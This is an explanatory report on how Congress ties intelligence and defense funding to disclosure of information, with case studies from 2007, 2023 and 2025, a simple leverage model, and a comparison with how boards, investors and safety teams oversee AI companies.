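# Control of Funding as a Tool of Oversight: Intelligence Agencies and AI Companies

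## How intelligence agencies and AI companies are funded and overseen

The power of the purse is a legislature's control over whether, when and on what terms the government spends public money. In the United States, Congress holds this power. Its committees use it partly to oversee the intelligence agencies, and can withhold some of an agency's money until the agency gives them the information they want. Private companies that build advanced AI systems also have overseers, meaning people or bodies that check an organization without running it day to day. These overseers, too, depend on information that the organization holds and outsiders cannot see. The two settings are otherwise very different, including in where the money comes from.

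### The path of an intelligence dollar

The Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has provided it by law. Stiff (2020), in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a legal guide from the Congressional Research Service, notes that a legislature and an executive could in principle each control some public money. Lawyers generally understand the American system to give only Congress access to public money.

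The US government funds intelligence through two budgets. The National Intelligence Program pays for work that serves national policymakers, including everything the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) does. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the President requested $81.9 billion for the national program, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on its bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The request for the military program was $50.0 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* (the Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second title since September 2025). The government discloses almost nothing about either request beyond these totals.

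The Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organizations, includes funding for CIA programs in a draft budget. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the draft, and the President sends the request to Congress with classified volumes called Congressional Budget Justification Books. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), these books explain and justify each program to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence.

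Their job is authorization, which means writing a law that permits a program and sets how much Congress may provide for it. Each committee drafts and votes on a bill. The Senate committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill 14 to 3 on May 20, 2026. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the President must sign it. According to *The Congressional Authorization and Appropriation Processes*, a 2009 memo from the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, the House intelligence committee shares responsibility for the military program's budget with the House Armed Services Committee, while in the Senate the Armed Services Committee is responsible for it.

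The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which contains that year's intelligence act as one division, does not disclose the CIA's budget. Section 6101 authorizes money for the government's intelligence activities without giving a figure, and section 6102 sets the amounts at those listed in a classified Schedule of Authorizations. Only a few sums are public, such as $514 million for the CIA's retirement fund. The schedule goes to the appropriations committees of both chambers and to the President, who passes the relevant parts to the agencies and may publish it only in narrow circumstances.

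The schedule nonetheless "has the status of law," according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. An agency that spends outside it therefore violates the law, even though the public cannot read the numbers. The committees also write a longer classified annex that describes what they intend the money for. Senators outside the intelligence committee may read the annex to the 2027 bill, subject to the committee's rules.

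At this point the CIA program is authorized but has no money. Funding it takes an appropriation, which is a separate law. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees draft it, and their defense subcommittees handle most of the intelligence budget, which appears as a secret lump sum inside the defense appropriations bill. Critics have long objected to this split between the committees that authorize programs and those that fund them. Both chambers vote again and the President signs again. For fiscal 2025, the President requested $73.4 billion for the national program. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion, including supplemental funding, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). Congress may still have moved a good deal of money between individual programs, which outsiders can't see from the totals.

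Finally, financial officers in the executive branch release the money in portions, and the agency can then sign contracts and pay people. Those officers also manage reprogramming, which means moving money already provided from one purpose to another.

### Section 504

Most government agencies can often spend an appropriation even if Congress never passed a separate authorization. Intelligence agencies face a stricter rule under Section 504 of the National Security Act, which Congress added in 1985 to the 1947 law that created the CIA. They can spend appropriated funds on an activity only if Congress "specifically authorized" those funds for it.

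Under the section, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), money counts as specifically authorized only to the extent that Congress has both authorized and appropriated it for that activity. If Congress authorizes $80 million for a program and appropriates $90 million, the agency may treat only $80 million as specifically authorized. The same limit applies if the two figures are reversed.

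One exception allows the CIA to draw on a contingency reserve if its director first notifies the intelligence and appropriations committees. An agency may also shift authorized money to a higher-priority activity if the shift meets an emergent need or makes a program more effective or efficient, and if the same committees receive notice. Under general law, agencies may pay one another for goods and services. No exception covers an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

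Senator John Warner, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, argued that "specifically authorized" means authorized by statute, so the committees' agreement is not enough. His speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993), discussed a transfer of money to speed up work on ground systems for imagery. The head of the CIA had notified the committees of the transfer in August 1993 and gone ahead, although no statute had authorized the money being moved. Congress ratified the transfer in that year's act. Warner added that where section 504 requires only notice, the two branches understood that agencies would get the committees' agreement before certain transactions went forward. Congress can lift the authorization requirement by law, and it has done so in stopgap funding acts when the annual authorization was late.

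### Why the intelligence committees exist

The committees that write these authorizations were created almost thirty years after the CIA. In 1949 Congress exempted the agency from disclosing its personnel, budget and operations, information legislators normally use to oversee a department. The Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026) describes Senate oversight in this period as little more than two temporary subcommittees that rarely met, typically with only the chairman and the CIA director present, and kept no records. Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a permanent committee in 1953, and the Senate rejected it in 1956 by 59 to 27. Leverett Saltonstall, one of the senators who had run the subcommittees, told colleagues that he knew as much about the CIA as he thought wise.

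That attitude changed in the 1970s. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying on antiwar activists at home, in violation of its charter. The Senate and House each set up a temporary committee to investigate, led by Frank Church in the Senate and eventually by Otis Pike in the House. The Church Committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents. It uncovered National Security Agency programs that monitored wire communications into and out of the country, and examined a long FBI campaign to disrupt political groups and discredit people including Martin Luther King, Jr. The Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* records that the committee's staff did not always get documents on time, even though President Gerald Ford had promised to cooperate. The committee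 concluded that the agencies had undermined citizens' rights mainly because nobody had applied the checks that the Constitution's framers designed.

The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee on May 19, 1976, by a vote of 72 to 22, and the House created its own on July 14, 1977. Kaiser (1978), in *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, called the Senate committee's authority over intelligence legislation and budgets "unprecedented."

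The founding resolution was stricter about money than about information. It expressed "the sense of the Senate" that agencies should hand over any document the committee requests (U.S. Senate, *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*). That opinion had no legal force, though the committee also received the power to issue subpoenas. The next section bars the Senate from appropriating money for the CIA and other named intelligence activities, except through stopgap measures, unless it has first passed an authorization. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 658* (1977) contains the same rule for the House. Both resolutions govern what legislators may vote on; section 504 later placed a matching limit on the agencies. The duty to inform became law in the intelligence act for fiscal 1981, which required agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed," according to the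 Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018).

### Inside an AI company

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fund the work with revenue from customers, money from investors and borrowing. No legislature approves an AI company's budget. Google's AI business is part of a much larger corporation.

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and normally approves the annual budget and the largest transactions. Many directors have other jobs and meet only periodically. They answer to ordinary shareholders in some companies and to a nonprofit or a trust in others. The executives run the company between meetings and decide how to divide people and equipment among projects. Investors supply capital in return for shares, and a large investor may negotiate further rights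 by contract, such as regular financial reports or a seat on the board.

The safety function consists of the teams that test models for danger, research how to make them safe, and advise on whether to release them. These teams are employees checking the work of colleagues who build the models, and the executives who set their budget are usually also responsible for the product schedule. The company's own rules determine whether the teams' advice can stop a release.

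Safety teams at AI companies need both money for salaries and access to compute, the specialized chips in large data centers used to train, test and run AI models. A team that wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may have to run the model through thousands of attempts, and a team studying how training produces bad behavior has to train models of its own. They compete for chips with the rest of the company, which could use them to serve paying customers or train its next product. A fully staffed safety team can therefore still be unable to run its experiments. More money does not quickly solve this, because chips are often committed long in advance and a new data center takes a long time to build.

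### What overseers need to see

For the intelligence committees, access means documents, briefings and the details of particular programs. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 includes typical requests. The committees asked for a briefing within 30 days on who worked in a unit called the Director's Initiatives Group and which funds paid them. They gave agencies 90 days to report on every mobile system used to send classified information, including its cost and number of users. They also complained that there was no working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine, though an earlier law required one, and that the agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries" about it.

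Secrecy makes oversight harder. Legislators who oversee farm programs hear from farmers, reporters and academics when something goes wrong. Few outsiders can see a secret program well enough to complain about it, so the legislators who oversee it depend heavily on the agency to learn that there is anything to ask about. They also cannot freely discuss what they learn with outside experts. Some classified programs are restricted further, to people whom officials have individually approved. In its report on the 2027 bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that walls between military and intelligence programs of this kind "impede oversight."

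An AI company's equivalent of a program file is a set of technical records. Test results show what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. Incident reports cover events such as a security breach or a model acting outside its instructions. Access to internal models matters because a company may use unreleased systems, which can be more capable than anything the public has tried. Compute records show which training runs the company carried out, how large they were, and how much computing capacity the safety teams actually received.

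Companies have their own reasons to keep this material confidential. Rivals could copy a training method, and thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. A detailed account of a dangerous capability might help someone use it, and an incident report might be used in a lawsuit. Companies protect the material with confidentiality agreements and restricted computer systems, much as governments protect theirs with classification. A director has a general right to company information that an outsider lacks, but in practice reads what executives prepare and has to know that a test took place before asking for the result. Government buyers want some of the same material. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and its House counterpart have urged intelligence agencies to seek to evaluate the training data and weights of AI systems they are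 considering.

Congress can withhold money from an intelligence agency that does not disclose information. Funding can also be guaranteed to protect the people doing the oversight. An AI company might promise its safety teams a budget or a share of compute so that nobody can deprive them of resources, though such a promise does not oblige anyone to disclose anything. Those who might have real leverage over an AI company include its board, investors, lenders, and government customers. It is unclear whether anyone overseeing AI safety has power over funding comparable to that of Congress.

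## How withholding money can force disclosure

Congress can use an agency's budget to get information in several ways, some of which involve no explicit threat. Committees learn a good deal because agencies have to explain what they want money for. Congress can also forbid spending on a particular activity, control whether an agency moves money from one purpose to another, or cut the agency's budget. The most direct way to tie money to information is a fence, a clause that withholds part of a budget until the agency meets a stated condition, such as delivering a report.

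### The five instruments

When officials justify their budget requests and brief the committees, they have a reason to answer questions because the committee members will draft the next authorization. But no particular sum depends on any particular answer. The U.S. Congress required the agencies, in section 6804 of the intelligence act for fiscal 2026, to send their classified justification materials to the appropriations committees as well as the intelligence committees. It also told the Director of National Intelligence to summarize the agencies' spending on drug control, by project and subproject, within 30 days of submitting the budget materials. The section sets no penalty for a late or incomplete summary.

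Requests without a penalty are easy to neglect. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the committee has historically not received timely notice when agency heads declassify sensitive information. The committee responded by directing them, again without a penalty, to give notice immediately.

A fence penalizes an office for not reporting by limiting what it can spend. A typical fence might let an office spend only 75 percent of its budget until its director gives the intelligence committees a certain report. The public text of the fiscal 2026 act contains no fence on money, although its classified annex could. Legislators tied money to information in disputes in 2007, 2023 and 2025, and the fiscal 2008 intelligence bill passed by the U.S. Congress has a section titled "Limitation on use of funds."

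The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) is a current example, though it concerns nuclear weapons facilities rather than intelligence. Proposed in December, the stopgap bill would extend temporary funding to March 19, 2027. One clause covers a special spending authority for a list of Energy Department projects, including one at Sandia National Laboratories. Officials could use the authority only if the Director of the Office of Management and Budget and the Secretary of Energy each notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees at least three days before each use.

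The clause withholds all the money that officials would spend under this authority, without specifying a dollar figure or percentage. The ban covers money "apportioned, obligated, or expended," meaning released to the agency, committed (for example, by a contract) or paid out. Both officials must notify the two appropriations committees before any money is released, so a letter from the Secretary alone would not be enough. The clause does not require notice to the armed services committees, which authorize nuclear weapons programs.

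The clause also has no waiver provision, which would let an official set the restriction aside. Many restrictions have one. For example, the fiscal 2026 intelligence act bars agencies from contracting with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, but allows the Director of National Intelligence to create a waiver process. An agency head who uses it must state in writing that the purchase is essential for national security and that no reasonable alternative exists, and the committees receive this justification within 30 days after the waiver. If a fence had a waiver like this, an agency could get its money by explaining why it had not met the condition.

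Even without a waiver, the House fence would be easy to satisfy. It requires notice but not approval, and does not specify what the notice must contain, so two short letters would release the money. If the committees wanted to know why a project was late or over budget, they would have to write the condition to require an explanation.

Congress can apply the same method to a legal power instead of money. Section 6502 of the fiscal 2026 act lets the CIA disable or seize drones that threaten its sites, but only after its director has given the intelligence committees and several other recipients a list of the areas where it may do so. The director must send an updated list by March 31 each year. If it is late, the CIA cannot use the power until the list arrives.

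A rider forbids spending on a named activity. Section 6307 of the same act, for example, bars agencies from using National Intelligence Program money for practices that discriminate in violation of the Constitution or federal law. An agency cannot lift the ban by handing over documents. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 contains other riders, including one that would stop the Department of Homeland Security from using National Intelligence Program money to move its intelligence office into a building the department does not own.

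Stiff uses "rider" more broadly, for any condition or limit that Congress places on spending, which would include a fence. The narrower meaning helps separate clauses meant to obtain information from those meant to change conduct, which can also look like fences. For example, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would deny National Intelligence Program money to the National Labs, the Energy Department's research centers, unless they refuse entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The labs could get the money by changing their entry rules, without giving the committee any new information.

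Committees gain influence during the year when an agency seeks their consent to reprogram money, which means moving it from one purpose to another. Under the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, agencies may spend their fiscal 2026 money "subject to applicable reprogramming procedures." Officials have to explain a proposed change, and a committee can delay its consent until they answer its questions.

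Some clauses require committee approval. A draft transportation bill for fiscal 2027, for example, would require the Secretary of Transportation to "obtain reprogramming approval" from both appropriations committees before using certain statutory powers (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, presidents have argued that a committee cannot legally veto an executive action on its own. Agencies usually ask for approval anyway, because they will need the same committee's help next year. However, an approval requirement gives the committee no leverage over an agency that is content with its budget and has nothing to ask for.

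A committee can threaten to cut an agency's funding to get information, but once the cut becomes law, delivering a report will not restore the money. The fiscal 2026 act authorized about $678.9 million for an account that the Director of National Intelligence manages. The 2027 bill from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence would authorize $568 million, or 16 percent less. The reduction may just reflect a smaller office, because the bill would also close several units under the Director. In both years, the account also receives classified amounts.

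### The Jay Treaty papers

Members of Congress sought information this way long before the CIA existed. *Congressional Access to Executive Branch Information* (Fisher 2001), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a 1796 dispute over the Jay Treaty with Britain. The Senate had approved the treaty, but carrying it out required a $90,000 appropriation, which the House also had to pass. Representative Edward Livingston proposed asking President George Washington for the American negotiator's instructions and correspondence, except for any papers that were improper to disclose because of an ongoing negotiation. The House agreed by 62 to 37.

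Washington refused. He argued that foreign negotiations needed secrecy, that only the Senate had a part in making treaties, and that the House could demand such papers only for an impeachment. Alexander Hamilton, who had left the government but still advised him, warned that letting either chamber routinely call for confidential papers would be fatal to the government's negotiating power. These papers, however, were hardly secret. The Senate had received them, a House committee had read them, and one representative remarked that any of his colleagues could have read them during a ten-week period.

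Representative Samuel Maclay then proposed that the House decline to carry out the treaty given the information it had. The House never voted on his resolution. A test vote on the treaty split 49 to 49, and the appropriation later passed 51 to 48. Although 62 members had voted to request the papers, only 48 voted to refuse the money.

Fisher thinks that if the opponents had kept a narrow majority, Washington would have shared the papers with the House, or at least with a few members whose votes he needed. This is plausible but impossible to check. More broadly, he thinks Congress can win most disputes over information "if it has the will." In 1796 the House lacked that will, because enough members wanted the treaty to go ahead without the papers.

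### Five conditions for leverage

The House had the legal power to refuse the $90,000 but still did not get the papers. Whether control of money can force disclosure depends on five conditions, which can also be used to judge how much leverage a company's board, investors or customers have.

Withholding money can force disclosure only if the agency has no other source of money. Two laws that Stiff describes help Congress. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires agencies to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury, which keeps them dependent on Congress. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend in violation of a condition that Congress has set, and a willful violation is a crime. But Congress sometimes makes exceptions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill would let the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, pay for some arrangements with foreign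 countries using money that Congress did not appropriate.

Congress also weakens its position when it provides money years ahead. In June 2026, after talks on restricting immigration enforcement collapsed, lawmakers approved $70 billion for enforcement (Shutt, 2026, *Why Congress separated immigration funding from oversight*). The money is meant to last through nearly the end of President Donald Trump's second term. A threat to next year's immigration budget now puts less pressure on the agencies, because they can draw on the money they already have.

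Congress must also be able to withhold part of an agency's budget without stopping all of its work. Legislators are unlikely to shut down satellite surveillance because a report is late, and agency officials know this. Withholding money for a director's office, its travel or a new program until the report arrives is easier, since the work that legislators value most can continue. It helps if the budget lists these items separately.

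A threat to a whole bill can occasionally work when the request is small. Fisher recounts that in 1993, Republican senators wanted CIA files on a nominee for a Defense Department post. Senator John Warner had placed a hold on the intelligence authorization bill, an informal step that lets a single senator stop the Senate from taking up a bill. He agreed to release it after the CIA said it would search for the files, a small concession because the agency did not promise to hand them over.

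Carrying out the threat must harm the overseer's interests less than staying uninformed would. In 1796 refusing the money would have blocked a treaty that half the House supported. An intelligence committee that withholds money might weaken a program, or be blamed if an attack follows. Legislators can estimate these harms fairly well, but the harm from missing information is much harder to estimate because they don't know what the information is. They may therefore give up even when it would have justified withholding the money.

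Disclosure must end the penalty, because officials who expect more demands after every answer have less reason to start answering. The CIA regains its power over drones on the day the director delivers the list, whatever the committees think of it. If Congress instead withheld money until a committee declared itself satisfied, the committee could reject an evasive answer, but it could also keep adding questions.

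Finally, the overseer must be able to tell whether disclosure was complete. An agency can deliver a report on time but leave out the important part. Sometimes the agency also helps decide what the committees should be told. Under section 6501 of the fiscal 2026 act, the CIA director defines which of the agency's expenditures are "novel and significant" and must therefore be reported to Congress. The director must brief the committees on the definition, but they may find it hard to judge without knowing what it excludes.

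Intelligence budgets can be incomplete. *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the House bill describes a "significant" amount of intelligence money as missing from the budget justification materials and poorly reported during the year. Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has achieved a clean audit. The bill would require agencies to report the full cost of every program and, according to the House Intelligence Committee, prohibit them from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees.

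The committees also need sources that an agency's leaders do not control, because a ban on concealment does not reveal what the agency has concealed. The House bill would give law enforcement powers to the intelligence agencies' inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct. Under the Senate bill, an inspector general who learns that a whistleblower intends to contact the intelligence committees would have to give that person security guidance within seven days.

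### A simple model

A small arithmetic model shows how the conditions combine. It simplifies by treating an agency as one person deciding about one request, and by measuring money, secrecy and embarrassment on the same scale.

Let F be the value of the fenced money to the agency, p the chance that the fence holds if the agency stays silent, and D the agency's cost of disclosing. If the agency discloses, it gets the money and bears the cost, so it ends up with F − D. If it stays silent, it gets the money only when the fence fails, which is worth (1 − p) × F on average. Disclosing is better when F − D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to:

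p × F > D

Suppose that F is 10 and D is 5. These numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| | Fence likely to hold (p = 0.9) | Fence likely to fail (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| p × F, compared with D = 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Result if the agency discloses | 5 | 5 |
| Average result if it stays silent | 1 | 7 |
| Better choice for the agency | Disclose | Stay silent |

The fence and the secret are the same in both columns, and only the agency's estimate of how likely Congress is to hold firm differs. With these numbers, that estimate must be above 50 percent for the fence to work. Another source of money would lower F, since the agency would miss the fenced money less. If carrying out the threat would hurt Congress too much, p falls.

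A larger fence can make up for officials' doubts that legislators will enforce it, up to a point. With p at 0.3, raising F from 10 to 20 raises the agency's expected loss from 3 to 6, just above the cost of disclosure. But a larger fence also does more harm to programs that legislators support, so officials may find it less believable. If doubling the fence lowered p to 0.2, the expected loss would be only 4 and the agency would stay silent.

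What an agency loses by disclosing information (D) varies even more. A routine report may take only some staff time, while releasing records of an illegal program could end careers. If D were 12, a fence worth 10 would fail to force disclosure even if it were certain to hold. The model therefore suggests that fences work best for information an agency does not much mind giving up, and may fail for the information a committee most needs.

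The basic formula assumes that disclosure always releases the money. Suppose instead that p is 0.9 but officials expect only a 60 percent chance of getting the money after they disclose. Disclosing is then worth 6 − 5 = 1 on average, the same as staying silent. The formula also assumes that the agency discloses everything. If officials can satisfy the committee with an incomplete report that costs them 1 instead of 5, they end up with 9, and the committee may never learn what they left out.

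The model leaves out that agencies deal with the same committees every year. Officials who refuse a request may lose goodwill they need for the next budget. But if they agree, they may face the same request again, as Hamilton feared, which gives them a reason to withhold even harmless papers.

### Guaranteed funding

A fence puts pressure on an agency, while guaranteed funding protects the people who receive it, whether or not they oversee the agency.

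A draft funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contains a guarantee of this kind. It would give the International Trade Administration $590 million for fiscal 2027, of which "not less than $16,400,000" must go to enforcing duties on unfairly priced or subsidized imports from China. The agency's leaders could spend more than this on enforcement but could not spend the minimum on anything else, and the guarantee would not require them to disclose anything.

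Congress can also set minimum staffing levels. Section 6504 of the fiscal 2026 intelligence act requires the CIA to have at least six chaplains, three of them full-time employees and three contractors. They must work exclusively as chaplains, so managers can't meet the minimum with people who also do other jobs. The director must certify to Congress every year whether the agency is meeting the requirements, but no money depends on the certification.

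An overseer with a guaranteed budget can hire auditors or technical experts to check whether an agency's answers are complete. Guaranteeing the agency's own budget makes it harder for the overseer to get information, because the overseer can no longer threaten to withhold the money.

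## Three cases in which Congress tied money to information

In disputes that began in 2007, 2023 and 2025, legislators tied funding to specific information and eventually saw at least part of it. Officials also had other reasons to give way each time. They usually face several pressures when deciding whether to answer a committee, so the effect of money is hard to isolate.

### The Israeli strike in Syria

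On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. US intelligence officials believed it was a nuclear reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush's administration refused to discuss the strike in public and briefed only a few legislators. One of them was Representative Pete Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, who complained publicly in October that most of Congress knew nothing.

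The committees already felt ignored. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's chairman, said at a November hearing that the administration treated oversight requests with "indifference, if not out-right disdain." He added that officials had withheld even unclassified documents, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists.

Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, told the senators on November 13 that the only way to make agencies share information was to warn them that otherwise "you're not going to get the money." Senator Kit Bond, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, called this a "game-changing scenario," but the idea dates back at least to the Jay Treaty dispute.

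In December, House and Senate negotiators finished the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2008. Section 328, which Hoekstra had proposed, barred officials from spending certain funds on a classified program, unnamed in the public text, until every member of both intelligence committees had received a briefing on intelligence about the strike.

Secrecy News reviewed earlier legislation and found that the intelligence committees had not used their budget authority this way since Bush took office. A former staffer told the newsletter that he could not remember them ever doing so, although other committees often withheld money until they received a report. His account is one person's memory of three decades, and outsiders cannot check the classified annexes for earlier cases.

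The staffer traced the clause to Hamilton's testimony. Hamilton may have helped persuade senators to accept it, but Hoekstra served in the House and was already pressing for wider briefings before Hamilton spoke.

The fence in section 328 never took effect. Bush vetoed the bill on March 8, 2008, mainly because another section would have limited CIA interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual. Three days later the House voted 225 to 188 to override the veto, well short of the required two-thirds. Congress passed no other intelligence authorization act for that year.

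Intelligence officials briefed the committees anyway on April 24, 2008, more than seven months after the strike. They showed reporters photographs and video of the reactor the same day.

The fence may have contributed to this, because the committees were about to draft their fiscal 2009 bills and could have repeated the clause. But Bush said that earlier disclosure would have increased the risk of a confrontation in the Middle East, and that he now wanted to send a message to North Korea, which was negotiating over its own nuclear program. A secret briefing would have satisfied section 328, but officials also went to the press, so diplomacy probably explains their timing better than the fence does.

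### The Trump, Biden and Pence documents

In August 2022, FBI agents searched Donald Trump's Florida home for classified records he had kept after leaving office. Over the next few months, officials also obtained classified records from the homes of President Joe Biden and former Vice President Mike Pence, and from an office Biden had used. Authorities recovered about 300 classified records from Trump and about 20 from Biden, according to The Hill's *In battle with DOJ over classified docs*.

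The Senate intelligence committee wanted to see the documents, or at least an assessment of their contents, to judge the possible harm to national security. It also wanted to know whether the intelligence agencies had done enough to limit that harm. Senators said they had no interest in the details of the criminal investigations.

On January 25, 2023, Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, told the committee in a closed meeting that she could not share the documents while special counsels were investigating Trump and Biden. (A special counsel is a prosecutor whom the attorney general appoints to work with some independence from the Justice Department.) Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican on the committee, then threatened to hold up Biden's nominees for any department until the administration provided the documents.

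On February 28, officials briefed the "Gang of Eight," the top four leaders in Congress and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. The Senate committee's leaders, Warner and Rubio (2023), wrote in *Statement of Senate Intel Chair Warner and Vice Chair Rubio* that the meeting "left much to be desired."

By early spring, committee members were openly discussing funding as leverage. Senator Marco Rubio told The Hill that agencies constantly ask the committee to approve reprogramming, and that "some steps have already begun." Senator James Lankford said the committee could fence part of the Justice Department's money until officials were "operating in full faith," or cut the department's budget for the next year.

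Delaying a reprogramming request is easier than imposing a fence because it requires no new law or presidential signature. The committee can simply decline to answer. Rubio did not say which requests the committee had delayed or how much money they involved, so it is hard to know how much the delays hurt anyone.

The pressure may also have fallen on the wrong people. The intelligence committee authorizes only the intelligence part of the Justice Department's budget, and it was unclear who had decided to refuse. Rubio complained that Haines and Attorney General Merrick Garland each attributed the decision to the other. Delaying an intelligence agency's request would put little direct pressure on a prosecutor worried about a criminal case.

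In early April, the Justice Department gave the Gang of Eight a first batch of documents, with the rest to follow in stages, according to Axios' *Congress given access to Trump, Biden and Pence classified docs*. The group included Rubio and Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, but not Lankford or Cotton. Warner said he thought the most challenging documents had yet to arrive.

The Hill's *‘Gang of Eight’ now has access to classified documents* called this a "capitulation" that followed threats to withhold funding. Tucker, Balsamo and Merchant's *AP report* (2023) described the same access, citing five people familiar with the matter, but did not mention funding. Neither article quotes an official saying that money had changed the department's position.

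The timing only partly supports the funding explanation. In late March, Garland told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the two sides had made "quite a bit of progress" and that an agreement was possible. So a deal was close before Rubio's remarks on reprogramming appeared, although the delays he described had already begun. Garland also had a reason to sound cooperative, because the committee drafts his department's funding.

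Cotton's threat against nominees also added pressure, and he could carry it out alone. Any senator can slow a confirmation by refusing to let the Senate skip procedural steps. But Biden's party held the majority, so it could still confirm nominees if it was willing to take the time.

The administration also needed Congress to renew Section 702, a law that allows the government to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Garland and Haines made the request on February 28, the day of the unsatisfactory briefing. The law was due to expire at the end of 2023, so officials had good reason to keep the intelligence committees friendly. But a threat to let it lapse would have been hard to believe, because Warner and Rubio had both voted to renew it in 2018.

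Garland's explanation was that the department had to balance the committee's rights against the needs of the investigations. Giving eight people access in stages roughly fits such a compromise. Prosecutors may have become less worried about sharing the documents as their work advanced. Money was probably one of several pressures, and the public evidence doesn't show that it was decisive.

### The boat-strike videos

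The most recent case concerns the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which oversee the military, rather than the intelligence committees. In September 2025, US forces began striking boats off Latin America that they said were carrying drugs. During the first operation, on September 2, a second strike killed two people who had survived the initial one.

Legislators responded through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave both armed services committees unedited video of the strikes, according to Army Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* (2025). The committees also wanted the orders authorizing the strikes, as Michigan Public's *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill* reported. Another condition was a report on the military's lessons from the war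 in Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes*.

The House passed the bill 312 to 112 on December 10, 2025. The Senate passed it 77 to 20 a week later, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025), and President Trump signed it the next day.

Congress received some of the information before the funding restriction became law. Hegseth briefed legislators on the campaign on December 16. The next day, shortly before the Senate vote, the admiral who had ordered the September 2 attack appeared before the armed services committees in a classified session that included video of the attack.

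The pending fence may have encouraged this, but the committees were already investigating that strike, and the deaths of the survivors had caused a public controversy. The session covered only one strike, while the act required video of the whole campaign. Showing a video in a closed room also gives a committee less than handing over a copy, because staff can replay a copy and compare it with other records.

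Six months later, the Senate committee still wanted the videos. Its defense bill for fiscal 2027 would let the Secretary's office spend no more than 25 percent of its travel money, instead of 75 percent, until he meets seven conditions. The text is in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy on a website that tracks legislation. Section 354 would require him to provide:

- unedited video of the boat strikes
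- unredacted investigations of civilian harm from three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 and one on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026
- an unredacted investigation that the head of US Special Operations Command ordered on January 20, 2026
- a report on allied support for Ukraine
- the department's procedures for notifying Congress about sensitive activities
- a certification that the department has carried out another legal requirement, which Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, describes as concerning contractor support for clandestine and intelligence work
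- whatever he still owes under a law on sharing execute orders, the written orders to carry out military operations

The Minab investigation may be the most sensitive item. According to Stassis, an American cruise missile hit the school on the first day of the war with Iran and killed at least 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) reported that the demand had support from both parties.

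Section 354 has no waiver. It would also require the Pentagon's chief financial officer to report every 30 days on how much travel money the office has available, has committed and has spent. The committees could then see how close the office was to the limit, or whether it had exceeded it.

A limit on part of a budget has no direct effect until the office has spent the rest. If the Secretary's office spreads its travel evenly over a fiscal year, which begins in October, it reaches a 75 percent limit at the end of June. The Senate committee approved its larger fence on June 10, 2026, before the smaller one would have stopped any trips. Officials could foresee the limit, but they could also expect to delay until it no longer applied. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, and the office now pays for travel with the next year's money, which the old limit does not cover.

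At the same even pace, the office would reach a 25 percent limit much sooner, at the end of December. If Congress passed the bill after that, the office might already be over the limit and could commit no more travel money until it met all seven conditions.

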